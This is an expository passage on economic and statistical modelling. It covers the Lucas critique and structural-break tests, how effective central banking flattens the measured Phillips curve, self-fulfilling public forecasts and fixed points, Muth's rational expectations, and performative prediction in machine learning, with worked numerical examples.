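The test gives a false alarm in about 5% of samples when nothing has changed. When policy did change, the test typically found a shift in about 6% of samples, and in 16% at most. An economist with only one history to test would probably have missed the change, as Lindé said. But Rudebusch argued that this was mainly because the coefficients had hardly moved. Similar tests had found breaks in the Federal Reserve's behavior and in several other models, so they could detect large shifts.

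The size of the shifts depends on the measure. When Rudebusch traced shocks through the full model, including the responses of output and interest rates, the paths differed little from one policy rule to another. But in one of the plausible models, the coefficients on past inflation added up to between 0.72 and 0.90, depending on the rule. That range is wide enough to matter to a central bank. If output stayed at its normal level, a shock that raised annual inflation by one percentage point for one quarter would eventually leave prices about 0.9% higher if the sum were 0.72 and 2.5% higher if it were 0.90.

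Rudebusch also had to change the early rule. When a central bank raises interest rates by less than the rise in inflation, borrowing becomes cheaper in real terms, which can raise inflation further. His method needed a stable economy, so he raised the early rule's response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1, and raised the later rule's response too. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, kept a weak early response. In their simulations, the move to a stronger response made inflation and output much less volatile, as happened in the United States. The usual tests assume that random errors are equally large before and after the change, and when that is false they are much less able to detect a shift. After Lubik and Surico corrected for this, they found shifts in both the simulated and the US data.

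The disagreement thus depends partly on whether the Federal Reserve's policy before Volcker was weak enough to destabilize the economy. The historical data may not settle such questions. Vansteenberghe cites a 2010 study by Sophocles Mavroeidis in which the data after 1979 were consistent with both a stabilizing response to inflation and one too weak to be stabilizing.

Some large changes barely show up in forecast errors. In *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, Hendry and Santos (2010) simulated 100 periods of two related variables. After period 75, they changed every coefficient by far more than is likely in a real economy but kept the variables' long-run averages the same. A Chow test detected this less than 13% of the time. When they changed only the intercepts, by much smaller amounts that moved the averages, the test detected it almost every time, even if the change lasted only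 one period. The model's forecasts tend to return to the old averages, so they go persistently wrong only if the averages move. A government could therefore rely on an equation that had become badly wrong about the effects of policy and see nothing unusual in its forecasting record.

### Do models built from individual decisions escape?

Many economists came to think they could avoid the problem by deriving their equations from the decisions of households and firms, which they call "microfounded" modeling. Estrella and Fuhrer tested this on US data from 1966 to 1997. They compared a backward-looking model, in which inflation depended on past inflation and output, with forward-looking models from the microfounded literature, in which it depended on the inflation people expected next. They checked whether each model's equations for inflation and output stayed the same after the third quarter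 of 1979.

| Model | Correlation of predicted with actual inflation after 1979 | Probability of so large a shift by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.93 | 35% |
| Forward-looking | −0.90 | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.15% |

The forward-looking models, which were designed to survive a change of policy, did worse than the backward-looking model, the kind Lucas criticized. But the simple forward-looking model failed only because average inflation and output had shifted, and it fitted so poorly that the test was unlikely to detect other changes. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, they rejected the backward-looking model too, although much less decisively.

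So the study refutes the idea that microfoundations guarantee stability, though it doesn't show that backward-looking models are safe. A model can be wrong about what firms want, what constrains them or how they form expectations, and a new policy may then shift its supposedly structural parameters. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) mentions a standard example, Calvo pricing, which assumes that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. That may be reasonable at 2% inflation, but at 50% firms would surely change prices more often.

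Noahpinion's *The Lucas Critique and hard money* (2012), a blog post, criticizes macroeconomists for deciding by consensus, without evidence, which models satisfy the critique, and for questioning some parts of a model while accepting others, such as the assumption that technology shocks don't depend on policy. Governments have not settled on one type of model. As of 2015, the French Treasury used both a microfounded model and one without explicit microfoundations.

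### How good policy can hide the Phillips curve

An estimated relationship can also fail when nobody outside the central bank has changed their behavior. Vansteenberghe draws on a 2020 paper in which Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro argue that the measurable Phillips curve flattens as a central bank gets better at controlling inflation.

Suppose that people always expect 2% inflation, and that

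inflation = 2% + 0.5 × output gap + cost shock,

where the output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level. The cost shock is +1 point when costs are high and −1 when they are low. The central bank lowers output by 1% when costs are high and raises it by 1% when they are low. Swings in demand also move output, by 3% in either direction at first, and by only 1% after the bank learns to offset most of them. The four combinations of demand and costs are equally common.

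| Demand and costs | Output gap, before | Inflation, before | Output gap, after | Inflation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong demand, high costs | 2% | 4% | 0% | 3% |
| Strong demand, low costs | 4% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Weak demand, high costs | −4% | 1% | −2% | 2% |
| Weak demand, low costs | −2% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A line fitted to the earlier data has a slope of 0.4, close to the true 0.5, but one fitted to the later data has a slope of zero. An economist who trusted the later line would tell the government that it could raise output without raising inflation. But 2% more output would add a percentage point to inflation, even before anyone's expectations changed.

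In Lucas's examples, policy changed people's decisions, whereas here firms set prices as before. The central bank's actions have removed most of the movements that economists could use to estimate the slope, and those that remain are mixed up with cost shocks. Some economists avoid this problem by comparing regions of one country, since a central bank with a single interest rate can't offset a boom in just one region. But as Vansteenberghe notes, they need another model to turn a regional slope into a national one.

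### What one regime cannot reveal

Vansteenberghe's October 2026 survey reviews seventy years of attempts to estimate the Phillips curve and central banks' policy rules. A central bank needs structural parameters to evaluate a new rule, but Vansteenberghe finds that the estimates provide something weaker: a good fit to one sample, the measured effect of a past event, a value that is right only if a particular model is true, or a range.

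This failure is hard to detect in economic data because different explanations can fit the same history equally well, as Thomas Sargent pointed out in 1976. Suppose again that 90% of any departure of the money supply from normal survives into the next period. One economist believes that prices respond one-for-one to the money supply people expect. Another believes that they respond to last period's money supply, with a coefficient of 0.9. The two theories make identical predictions under this rule, so no amount of data generated under it could tell them apart. If the central bank changes the rule so that only 50% survives, the first theory implies that the coefficient on last period's money supply falls to 0.5, while the second implies that it stays at 0.9.

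Economists can decide between these two theories using data that include a change of rule, but those data can't show that the chosen theory will hold under every other change. Robert Engle, Hendry and Jean-François Richard, who defined super exogeneity in 1983, wrote that for changes not yet seen it "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

Some parts of a policy may never appear in the data. If everyone believes that a central bank would raise interest rates drastically to stop runaway inflation, inflation may never run away, and nobody will observe what the bank would have done. Vansteenberghe therefore recommends that economists report ranges when the evidence doesn't support anything more precise, and that central banks choose policies suited to the whole range. These ranges can be very wide, and one estimate of how rigid prices are had no upper limit.

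### When the failure is large

Rudebusch's calculations give some idea of what determines the size of the failure. In one version of his model, the central bank's response to each point of inflation rises from 1.1 to 2.5 points, which changes the equation that forecasts output. The table gives that equation's coefficient on last period's output.

| How people behave | Weak response to inflation | Strong response to inflation |
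|---|---|---|
| Look ahead a little | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Look ahead a great deal | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Look ahead a great deal, and spending is twice as sensitive to interest rates | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The same policy change can thus do almost no harm to an old equation or ruin it. Sensitivity to the policy was the more dependable influence, because in another version of the model, with different timing, looking further ahead did not always produce larger shifts. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the sensitivity to interest rates in the main simulation, the Chow test's highest detection rate rose from 16% to 45%. He considered that sensitivity extreme for the whole economy, but said many economists believed the true figure was higher than the data suggested, for instance for business investment. Investment is sensitive in this way to Lucas's tax credit, because firms can exploit the credit by changing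 the date of a purchase.

The failure is therefore likely to be small when a policy stays within the range of past experience and people have little reason or opportunity to change their plans in response. It is likely to be large when a government replaces a whole system, as in 1914, or when people can gain a lot by acting early. Rudebusch warned that even an equation that had survived every past shift might be unsuitable for judging a rule outside historical experience. An AI advisor that has learned from decades of ordinary interest-rate decisions has some basis for predicting the effects of another one, but much less for predicting what would happen if the country adopted a new currency.

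## Can a public forecast come true when everyone reacts to it?

A public forecast can come true if the forecaster allows for people's reactions before publishing it. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that these reactions would falsify any widely accepted economic forecast. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) replied that there is usually a forecast that is still correct after everyone has heard it and responded. Herbert Simon made the same argument that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading or trailing candidate.

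### Why a correct forecast exists

Suppose a ministry publishes a forecast, y, of the share of hospital beds that will be full next month. The response function R gives the share that is actually full after people react to the forecast. Both y and R(y) are shares, so they lie between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if y = R(y), which makes y a fixed point of R.

A fixed point must exist if R is continuous, meaning that a slight change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. To see why, let g(y) = R(y) − y, the amount by which the outcome exceeds the forecast.

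- If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, so g(0) ≥ 0.
- If the forecast is 1, the outcome can't be higher, so g(1) ≤ 0.
- Because R is continuous, g is too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere along the way. At that point, R(y) = y.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate the proof with a square that has the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. A more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

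Suppose that when the ministry forecasts that a share y of hospital beds will fill, the share that actually fills is R(y) = 0.8 − 0.5y. If the ministry forecast empty hospitals, people would be careless and 80% of beds would fill. If it forecast full hospitals, people would be careful enough to keep the figure down to 30%. Solving y = 0.8 − 0.5y gives y = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53, so a published forecast of about 53% would come true.

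A forecaster who ignored the reaction might publish 80% and then see only 40% of beds fill. If the forecaster then publishes each month's outcome as the next month's forecast, the forecasts are 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55%, and so on. Each forecast is half as far from the fixed point as the last, and on the opposite side, so they settle at about 53%.

This fails if people react more strongly. Let R(y) = 1.25 − 1.5y, with the share limited to between 0 and 1. The fixed point is now 0.5, but a forecaster who starts close to it, at 0.6, will next publish 0.35, 0.73, 0.16 and 1, and then alternate between 0 and 1 forever without reaching the correct forecast. If the forecaster instead corrected only half of each error, the forecasts would approach 0.5, starting with 0.6, 0.475, 0.506 and 0.498.

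### When the response jumps

The ministry described earlier imposed distancing only if forecast infections were above 5,000 a week. Any forecast above that threshold led to 2,000 infections, and any other forecast led to 10,000, so no forecast could come true.

The ministry could make a correct forecast possible by acting gradually. Suppose it tightened the rules steadily as the forecast rose from 4,000 to 6,000, so that each extra infection in the forecast prevented four actual ones. A forecast of 5,200 would come true. The forecaster would have to be precise, though, because a forecast of 5,300 would lead to 4,800 infections.

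Only a downward jump can rule out a correct forecast, and downward jumps are common because officials often step in when a forecast is bad enough. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives the example of school counselors who give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a threshold. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still be right on average by choosing at random between two forecasts, one on each side of the jump. The ministry could do this by publishing 5,000 about 37.5% of the time and 5,001 otherwise. Infections would then average 5,000, in line with the forecasts, but every forecast would be useless to a hospital manager because it would be either 5,000 too low or about 3,000 too high.

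Uncertainty can rule out a correct forecast even without such a threshold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct forecast may not exist in an uncertain but otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. The two statements are compatible, but the original theorem doesn't cover every forecast that a government might want.

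### When several forecasts would come true

The theorem guarantees at least one correct forecast, but there may be several if people imitate one another, because R then slopes upward. If people instead do less of something when they expect more of it, R slopes downward and has at most one fixed point.

In Merton's bank example, let y be the forecast share of depositors who will withdraw their money, and suppose the share who actually do is R(y) = 3y² − 2y³, so that few people react to a small forecast run and most join a large one. Forecasts of 0, 50% and 100% would all come true, but the 50% forecast is unstable. If depositors expect 40% to withdraw, 35% do; if they then expect 35%, only 28% do, and the share keeps falling toward zero. If they start by expecting 60%, the share rises to 65%, then 72%, and eventually everyone withdraws.

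Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, considers the extreme case where everyone does exactly what they expect others to do. Any forecast then comes true if people fully believe it, and nobody could have worked out the result beforehand without knowing what people would expect. If people only partly believe the forecast, it fails, but the forecaster may still know what will happen. In one example, a forecaster knows that the outcome will be half the published number, so she announces 7/8 and correctly predicts 7/16 in private.

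Prices can have several fixed points too. *Who Keeps a Bubble Alive?* (2026) studies rational bubbles, in which people pay more for an asset than its income justifies because they expect to resell it. Under certain conditions, its basic model has exactly two positive bubble values that can sustain themselves. An analyst who knew everything about such a market except what people expected could not say which value would prevail. Publishing one of them might help bring it about, and whether an advisor may do that on purpose is as much an ethical question as a technical one.

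### What the forecaster has to know

To calculate a fixed point, a forecaster has to know R, including how much people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera calls these requirements stringent and notes that forecasters may never find the correct forecast even if it exists. Suppose people in the hospital example react only half as strongly as the ministry assumes, so that R(y) = 0.8 − 0.25y. The ministry publishes 53% and 67% of beds fill, whereas a forecast of 64% would have come true.

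In Perdomo's method, the forecaster learns from experience instead, publishing forecasts, observing the outcomes, and choosing each new forecast so that past errors in similar cases balance out. Perdomo proves that this produces calibrated forecasts, so that, for example, events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. The method works even if R jumps and the forecaster knows nothing about R. The remaining error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. A school district that makes thousands of predictions a year can get enough rounds, but a government that faces a new kind of epidemic once a decade can't, and R may have changed by the next one.

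People may also learn very little from calibrated forecasts. In another of Perdomo's examples, the true chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster can be calibrated by always publishing 50% or slightly more, but the outcome is then about as hard to predict as a coin toss. A forecast of 0 would be slightly wrong, since the event would have a 1% chance, but it would match the outcome 99 times in 100. A model that retrains on the data it generates may likewise settle where it fits those data best, which researchers call performative stability, even though another model could be more accurate.

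Palacio-Vera argues that forecasters sometimes need to know less than Grunberg and Modigliani assumed. When drivers choose between two roads, each wants the one that others avoid. If drivers correct only part of their error after each trip, traffic swings back and forth by smaller and smaller amounts and settles at a level that depends on the roads and the drivers' preferences. A forecaster who knows that level can publish it, and the forecast will eventually come true even if drivers don't fully believe it at first. This doesn't much help a ministry that needs an accurate forecast for next month. If drivers correct their whole error each time, traffic in the model never settles.

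### Muth: everyone makes the forecast

Grunberg and Modigliani imagined a forecaster who finds a fixed point and announces it. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements* (1961), Muth supposed that people in a market already expect what that forecaster would have announced. He called expectations "rational" if they are "essentially the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory". Individual firms may disagree and make mistakes, but their forecasts center on the true probabilities, given the information they have.

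A market for wheat shows what this means. Growers have to plant before they know the price. Suppose that buyers want 100 − 2p units of wheat at a price of p dollars, and that growers produce 10 + e units if they expect a price of e. The price that sells the whole crop satisfies 100 − 2p = 10 + e, so

p = 45 − 0.5e.

This is a response function, with growers' expectations in place of the published forecast. Its slope is minus the supply response divided by the demand response, here −1/2. If growers expect $40, they produce 50 units and the price drops to $25. Only an expectation of $30 comes true, because growers then produce 40 units and buyers want 40 at that price. Muth hypothesized that growers expect $30 on average. Bad weather may still push the price to $35 in some years, but if nobody could have foreseen the weather, the error doesn't show that growers were irrational.

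Earlier economists had often assumed that growers expect last year's price. After a year at $40, growers would expect $40 and get $25, expect $25 and get $32.50, and so on. In this "cobweb" theory, growers never notice that they get an unusually low price whenever they expect an unusually high one. Muth objected that an outsider who did notice could make money by storing the crop, farming, or selling price forecasts to growers. Those profits disappear only when growers' average expectation matches the theory's prediction.

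The main evidence for the cobweb theory was that the prices of hogs and some other farm goods rise and fall in regular cycles. Muth answered that random shocks alone can produce fairly regular cycles, and that the observed cycles were too long to fit the theory. In the basic cobweb model, price peaks should come less than three production periods apart, but the actual gaps tended to be longer. He warned against reading too much into this, since shocks that last several periods would also lengthen the cycles.

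If growers already expect $30, a ministry that announces $30 changes nothing. Muth concluded from his hypothesis that a public prediction would have no substantial effect unless the forecaster had inside information. On this view, the publication channel matters only if the forecaster knows something that people have not already taken into account. How much published forecasts change behavior in practice has to be measured.

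### What this offers a policy adviser

With rational expectations, Lucas could calculate how people would behave under an untried policy. The wheat market shows how the calculation works.

Suppose the government announces that it will buy 15 units of wheat every year for a food reserve, which raises total demand to 115 − 2p. An economist who assumes that growers will still expect $30, as they always have, predicts that they will produce 40 units and that the price will rise to $37.50. But growers who understand the program will plant more. The price they can correctly expect is now $35, at which they produce 45 units. The economist has overestimated the price rise by half and failed to predict the 5 extra units of wheat.

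If the government instead buys the wheat without warning after growers have planted, $37.50 is the right prediction for that year.

Sargent argues in *Rational Expectations* that a government can't reliably raise employment through unexpected inflation, or through any other policy that depends on fooling people, because people with rational expectations make no predictable errors for it to exploit. He limits this conclusion to policies that work only by causing forecasting errors, although some economists inferred that all policy was powerless. Taxes, for instance, change incentives even if everyone foresees them. People who pay a marginal rate of 20% every year will cut back their work less than people whose rate alternates between 10% and 30%, so a government has reason to keep tax rates steady.

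Even when people have rational expectations, more than one inflation rate may be possible. Sargent cites work by Robert Barro, David Gordon and Nancy Stokey in which knowing citizens' and officials' preferences and the country's technology is not enough to tell whether the government will choose low or high inflation. Its choice also depends on its reputation, so two countries with the same preferences and technology could have different inflation rates, each matching what people there expect. An adviser who assumed that a new policy would move the economy to the better of the two outcomes would be going beyond the theory.

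### What people say they expect

Muth wanted economists to test the hypothesis, and he cited two findings from surveys of farmers and businesses in the 1950s. The average expectation within an industry was more accurate than simple extrapolation and about as accurate as elaborate systems of equations, although individual firms disagreed considerably. Firms also usually expected smaller changes than those that occurred.

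The underestimates need not be a systematic error. Suppose that information available in advance moves the price of wheat up or down by $4, and that the weather later moves it up or down by another $3. Growers who use all the available information expect the $4 change but can't predict the effect of the weather. If an economist plots the changes they expected against the changes that occurred, the slope is 4²/(4² + 3²) = 16/25, or 0.64. On average, the growers expect 64 cents of each dollar of actual change, even though they use all the available information. Under the basic cobweb theory, the slope would be negative, but studies had found positive slopes below one.

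The slope alone can't show that growers are rational, because it would also be positive and below one if they noticed only half of the predictable change. A better test reverses the comparison and measures how much the price changed, on average, for each dollar of change that growers expected. That average is one dollar if they use all the information and two dollars if they notice only half of the predictable change. In *Rational Expectations* (Hoover and Young, 2013), a panel discussion among economists who took part in these debates, Michael Lovell recalls that Muth helped him design tests of this kind for data on the expectations of 135 American manufacturers.

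The early surveys covered people who forecast prices or sales for a living and lost money when they were wrong, so the surveys are weaker evidence about how households would respond to an unfamiliar tax.

### How people could learn the answer

Most growers have never written down a demand equation, so it is unclear how they would come to expect $30. *Rational Expectations and Learning from Experience* (1979) described economists as "strangely vague" about this. Muth had relied on competition to remove firms that forecast badly, but that works only if good forecasting is not too difficult or expensive. The economics blog Uneasy Money points out that Friedrich Hayek conceded in the 1930s that economists had no theory of how expectations become correct. It adds that Muth wrote about the price in a single market, which is much easier to learn than the behavior of a whole economy.

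Theories of adaptive learning are meant to fill the gap by assuming that people revise their expectations as they see the results. Whether expectations reach the fixed point depends on how people revise them. Suppose growers respond more strongly to the price they expect and produce 3e − 50 units, so p = 75 − 1.5e. The fixed point is still $30. The table compares growers who expect last year's price with growers who expect the average of all the prices they have seen. Both groups start by expecting $32.

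| Year | Growers copy last year: expected price | Actual price | Growers average past prices: expected price | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $32.00 | $27.00 | $32.00 | $27.00 |
| 2 | $27.00 | $34.50 | $27.00 | $34.50 |
| 3 | $34.50 | $23.25 | $30.75 | $28.88 |
| 4 | $23.25 | $40.13 | $30.13 | $29.81 |
| 5 | $40.13 | $14.81 | $30.05 | $29.93 |

The growers who expect last year's price to repeat make worse forecasts every year. Those who average past prices know nothing about demand, but by the fifth year they expect almost exactly the price that Muth's theory predicts. So people can reach rational expectations without understanding the economy, if it stays the same for long enough and they don't overreact to recent events.

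The same caution makes them slow to adjust when policy changes. In the first wheat market, the government's food reserve raises the fixed point to $35. If the price had been $30 for the 20 years before the reserve began, growers who don't understand the program and simply average all past prices will still expect only about $32.30 after ten years. Growers who copy last year's price would be within 50 cents of $35 by the fifth year. An economist who assumes rational expectations may therefore predict the eventual price correctly but be wrong about prices throughout a government's term in office.

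### What defenders reply

Muth never claimed that business owners do the economist's calculations or predict perfectly. Some growers may expect too much and others too little, but their errors largely cancel out in the market as long as they don't share the same mistake. He also thought the assumption of rational expectations was easy to modify. An economist can let some firms receive news late, or let everyone overreact to recent events, and see how prices change. In Muth's view, existing models of how economies change over time "do not assume enough rationality".

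Sargent argues that people who repeatedly forecast the same price have good reason to drop a rule that keeps failing in the same way. This argument is strongest for wheat growers and investors, who regularly learn the result and have money at stake, and weaker for a policy that a country has never tried.

Others defend rational expectations as a property of economic models more than as a description of people. In the discussion that Hoover and Young moderated, Neil Wallace called it "an equilibrium concept". He said that even the simplest account of supply and demand assumes that buyers don't think they are trading at a price of 10 when the price is 5. *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance* summarizes Lucas's related argument from the 1970s that if an economist believes a model, a profit-seeking person inside it should forecast as the model does. Otherwise the economist assumes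 that people keep making errors that the economist can already see.

This is a good argument against building predictable mistakes into a model without evidence for them. But *Change and Rationality in Macroeconomics and Finance* objects that people in such models never revise their understanding in ways the economist did not specify in advance. Real people sometimes do, and a new policy is likely to prompt it. Wallace himself asked whether treating people as if they know the model is consistent with the fact that somebody has to discover it.

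A model can also be consistent with people's expectations and still be false. St. Paul (2011), in *Toward a Political Economy of Macroeconomic Thinking*, imagines an economist who knows how the economy works but publishes a distorted model to influence the outcome. The government and the public both adopt it. The model has to match the data that appear once everyone is using it, but some false models do. If a ministry and the public both relied on one AI advisor, its forecasts could keep coming true even if it was wrong about what a different policy would do.

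## What happens when a prediction model is retrained on behavior it caused?

A machine-learning model's predictions can become self-confirming in this way without anyone planning it. Developers train the model on past data, people react to its predictions, and the developers retrain it on data that include those reactions. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out the conditions under which this cycle settles on a stable model, and showed that this model may not be the best one available.

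### A model that changes its own data

Most machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead use a distribution map, D(θ). Here θ stands for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) is the distribution of the data that appear once that model is in use. A loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly the model does on an observation z. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own use generates:

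PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ).

Suppose a transit agency forecasts daily ridership on a bus line, in thousands, and schedules buses to match. The model is a single number, θ, which is the forecast. A higher forecast puts more buses on the road, and better service attracts riders, so average ridership is 10 + 0.25θ. The agency's loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = θ²/2 − zθ,

where z is actual ridership. The first term represents the cost of the service. The second represents its benefit, which grows with both the number of riders and the number of buses. If the forecast had no effect on ridership, this loss would rank forecasts exactly as squared error does, and the agency would do best to forecast average ridership.

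A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that results from its use, so an agency that retrains it gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, meaning that no other model would do better if the agency used that model instead and people reacted to it.

The sensitivity of the map, ε, measures how strongly people react. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they generate differ by at most εd. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points in one set must move to turn it into the other. In the bus example, raising the forecast by 1,000 attracts 250 more riders, so ε is 0.25.

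### When retraining settles down

In the simplest kind of retraining, developers put a model into use, collect the resulting data, and replace the model with the one that fits those data best. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges to a single stable model under three conditions:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex. Plotted against θ, it forms a bowl whose slope rises by at least γ for each unit of θ.
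- The loss is β-smooth in the data. Changing an observation by one unit changes that slope by at most β.
- The sensitivity ε is below γ/β.

The slope of the agency's loss is θ − z, so γ and β are both 1, and an ε of 0.25 is well below the limit.

The proof compares what retraining does to two models that are a distance d apart.

1. By the definition of sensitivity, the data they generate differ by at most εd.
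2. Because the loss is smooth, the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεd at any θ.
3. Because the loss is strongly convex, the bottoms of the two bowls are at most βεd/γ apart. If they were further apart, the slopes would have to differ by more than βεd.

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, the distance to the stable model shrinks toward zero. In the bus example the factor is 0.25. An agency that starts with a forecast of 0 will next forecast 10, then 12.5, then 13.1, and its forecasts will approach 10/0.75, or about 13.3. With a factor of 0.99, reducing the error to a thousandth of its original size could take almost 700 rounds.

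If the loss is not strongly convex, even tiny reactions can keep retraining from settling. Suppose the loss is yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is 0.01θ. The best model is −1 for any positive outcome and 1 for any negative outcome. Retraining therefore jumps between −1 and 1 forever, although a model of 0 would be stable. Perdomo and colleagues construct a similar oscillation using a loss with a sharp kink, which violates smoothness. Forecasts can also grow without limit if people react too strongly. If each extra 1,000 riders in the bus forecast attracted 1,250 riders, the agency would forecast 10,000 riders, then 22,500, then about 38,100, then about 57,700, and so on.

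### Applicants who adapt to the score

Strategic classification is the study of people who change their data to get a better score. For example, if a bank scores loan applicants partly on how heavily they use their credit cards, applicants who know this use their cards less before applying. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation, an applicant who changes a feature by c loses c²/(2ε) in utility and gains c times the weight the bank gives the feature, through a lower predicted risk. The best choice is c = ε × weight. If the weight is 0.2 and ε is 5, every applicant reduces their card use by one unit. The sensitivity of the map thus measures how easily people can alter their data.

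The simulation used 18,357 real credit records and let applicants alter three of the ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to alter and diverged when they were very easy to alter. The theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.03. Yet in a smaller version with two features, retraining still converged at an ε of 25, though it oscillated at 100. A developer whose model doesn't meet the theorem's condition therefore can't conclude that retraining will fail to converge.

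The simulation assumes that applicants change their scores without changing their chance of repaying. But someone who pays down card debt may also become more likely to repay a loan. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) use this kind of case in *Introduction to Performative Prediction* to show how a model of people's responses can be wrong by allowing for changes in the features but not in the outcome.

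### A better forecast that the data never reveal

The bus agency's stable forecast is 13.3, but its optimal forecast is 20. Its performative risk is

θ²/2 − (10 + 0.25θ)θ = 0.25θ² − 10θ,

which is lowest at θ = 20. The table compares how four forecasts look on data from the stable point, where average ridership is 13.3, with how they would actually do.

| Forecast | Loss on data from the stable point | Ridership if the agency uses this forecast | Loss if the agency uses it |
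|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | −88.9 | 13.3 | −88.9 |
| 15 | −87.5 | 13.75 | −93.75 |
| 20 | −66.7 | 15 | −100 |
| 25 | −20.8 | 16.25 | −93.75 |

An analyst who tests the forecast of 20 on the agency's records will find it much less accurate than the current one. The records can't show that ridership would rise to 15 if the agency ran the extra buses. In another city, ridership might be 13.3 no matter what the agency forecast. Both cities would produce the same data at a forecast of 13.3, but a forecast of 20 would help one and harm the other. Sargent made the same point about rival theories of monetary policy.

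Starting with the optimal forecast doesn't help if the agency keeps retraining. At a forecast of 20, only 15,000 people ride the bus, so the forecast looks 5,000 too high. Based on those data, the agency expects a forecast of 15 to give a loss of −112.5. But when it adopts that forecast and cuts the service, ridership falls, and the actual loss is −93.75. Further retraining brings the forecast back to 13.3.

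The forecast of 20 does better only because this loss includes a credit for attracting riders. It is not more accurate, and an agency that cared only about squared error would prefer 13.3.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close when people react weakly and the loss is not very sensitive to the data. The guarantee can be loose. If the agency's forecast must lie between 0 and 30, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 15, but the actual gap is 6.7. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that the guarantee can also rule out nothing. Retraining converges when ε is below γ/β, but once ε exceeds half that level, the stable model can be the worst one available.

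### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to achieve a low performative risk. It can fit current conditions better, which they call learning, or it can move people toward conditions in which its loss is lower, which they call steering. If φ is the model now in use and θ is its replacement, then

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)].

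The first term measures learning and the bracket measures steering. Retraining optimizes only the first term. When the bus agency moves from 13.3 to 20, its loss under current conditions rises by 22.2, from −88.9 to −66.7. Steering then lowers the loss by 33.3, to −100, for a net improvement of 11.1.

Steering can also make predictions more accurate. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic show this with a coin flip that a prediction can bias. In a hypothetical classroom version, half the pupils sit on the left and half on the right, and where they sit has no effect on whether they pass an exam. Teachers encourage pupils with high predictions and neglect those with low ones. For every 10 percentage points a prediction is above or below 50%, the pupil's real chance of passing moves 8 points in the same direction.

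A model that predicts 50% for everyone is stable under retraining, but its average squared error is 0.25, the same as predicting 50% for a coin toss. A model that predicts certain success on the left and certain failure on the right changes the real chances to 90% and 10%, and its error is only 0.10. If the school retrains this model, the predictions become 90% and 10%, the real chances become 82% and 18%, and both continue toward 50% with further retraining. Each round makes the predictions less accurate, until the model converges to the least accurate one possible. But the most accurate model is accurate because it gives half the class a 90% chance of failing, and it would be just as accurate with the two sides reversed.

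The stable model in this example is also calibrated, because half the pupils it gives a 50% chance of passing do pass. Perdomo proved more generally that a predictor can satisfy very demanding calibration tests on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest possible performative risk.

In the economists' version of the problem, a stable forecast was also optimal. Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that the forecaster could predict the outcome perfectly if nobody heard the forecast, and a public forecast that matches the outcome it leads to has no error. Machine-learning models are usually imperfect, so, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, a model can be the best fit to the data it gives rise to while another model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would give rise to.

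Economists also studied a single forecast of an aggregate, such as a price or a vote share, which everyone hears. A school's or bank's model makes a separate prediction for each person, and each person may respond only to their own. The predictions can change the model's inputs as well as the outcomes, as when loan applicants stop using their cards. A ministry could correctly forecast that 50% of the class would pass without noticing that its model's predictions had determined which students passed.

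### When people react strongly

When people react strongly to a model's predictions, even a cleverer method than retraining is unlikely to find a stable model quickly in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem computer scientists expect has no fast solution method. How far above 1 εβ/γ must be depends on how close the approximation needs to be.

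This holds even for the kind of loss in the bus example and outcomes that respond linearly, if the model has many parameters that affect one another. An agency with one bus line can find its stable forecast with simple algebra, but an agency with hundreds of lines that compete for riders may have no practical way to find one.

Developers can force the factor below 1 by adding a penalty that makes the loss more strongly convex, but this changes the forecast that retraining settles on. If the bus agency added θ²/2 to its loss, retraining would settle faster, at a forecast of about 5.7. Ridership would be 11.4, twice the forecast.

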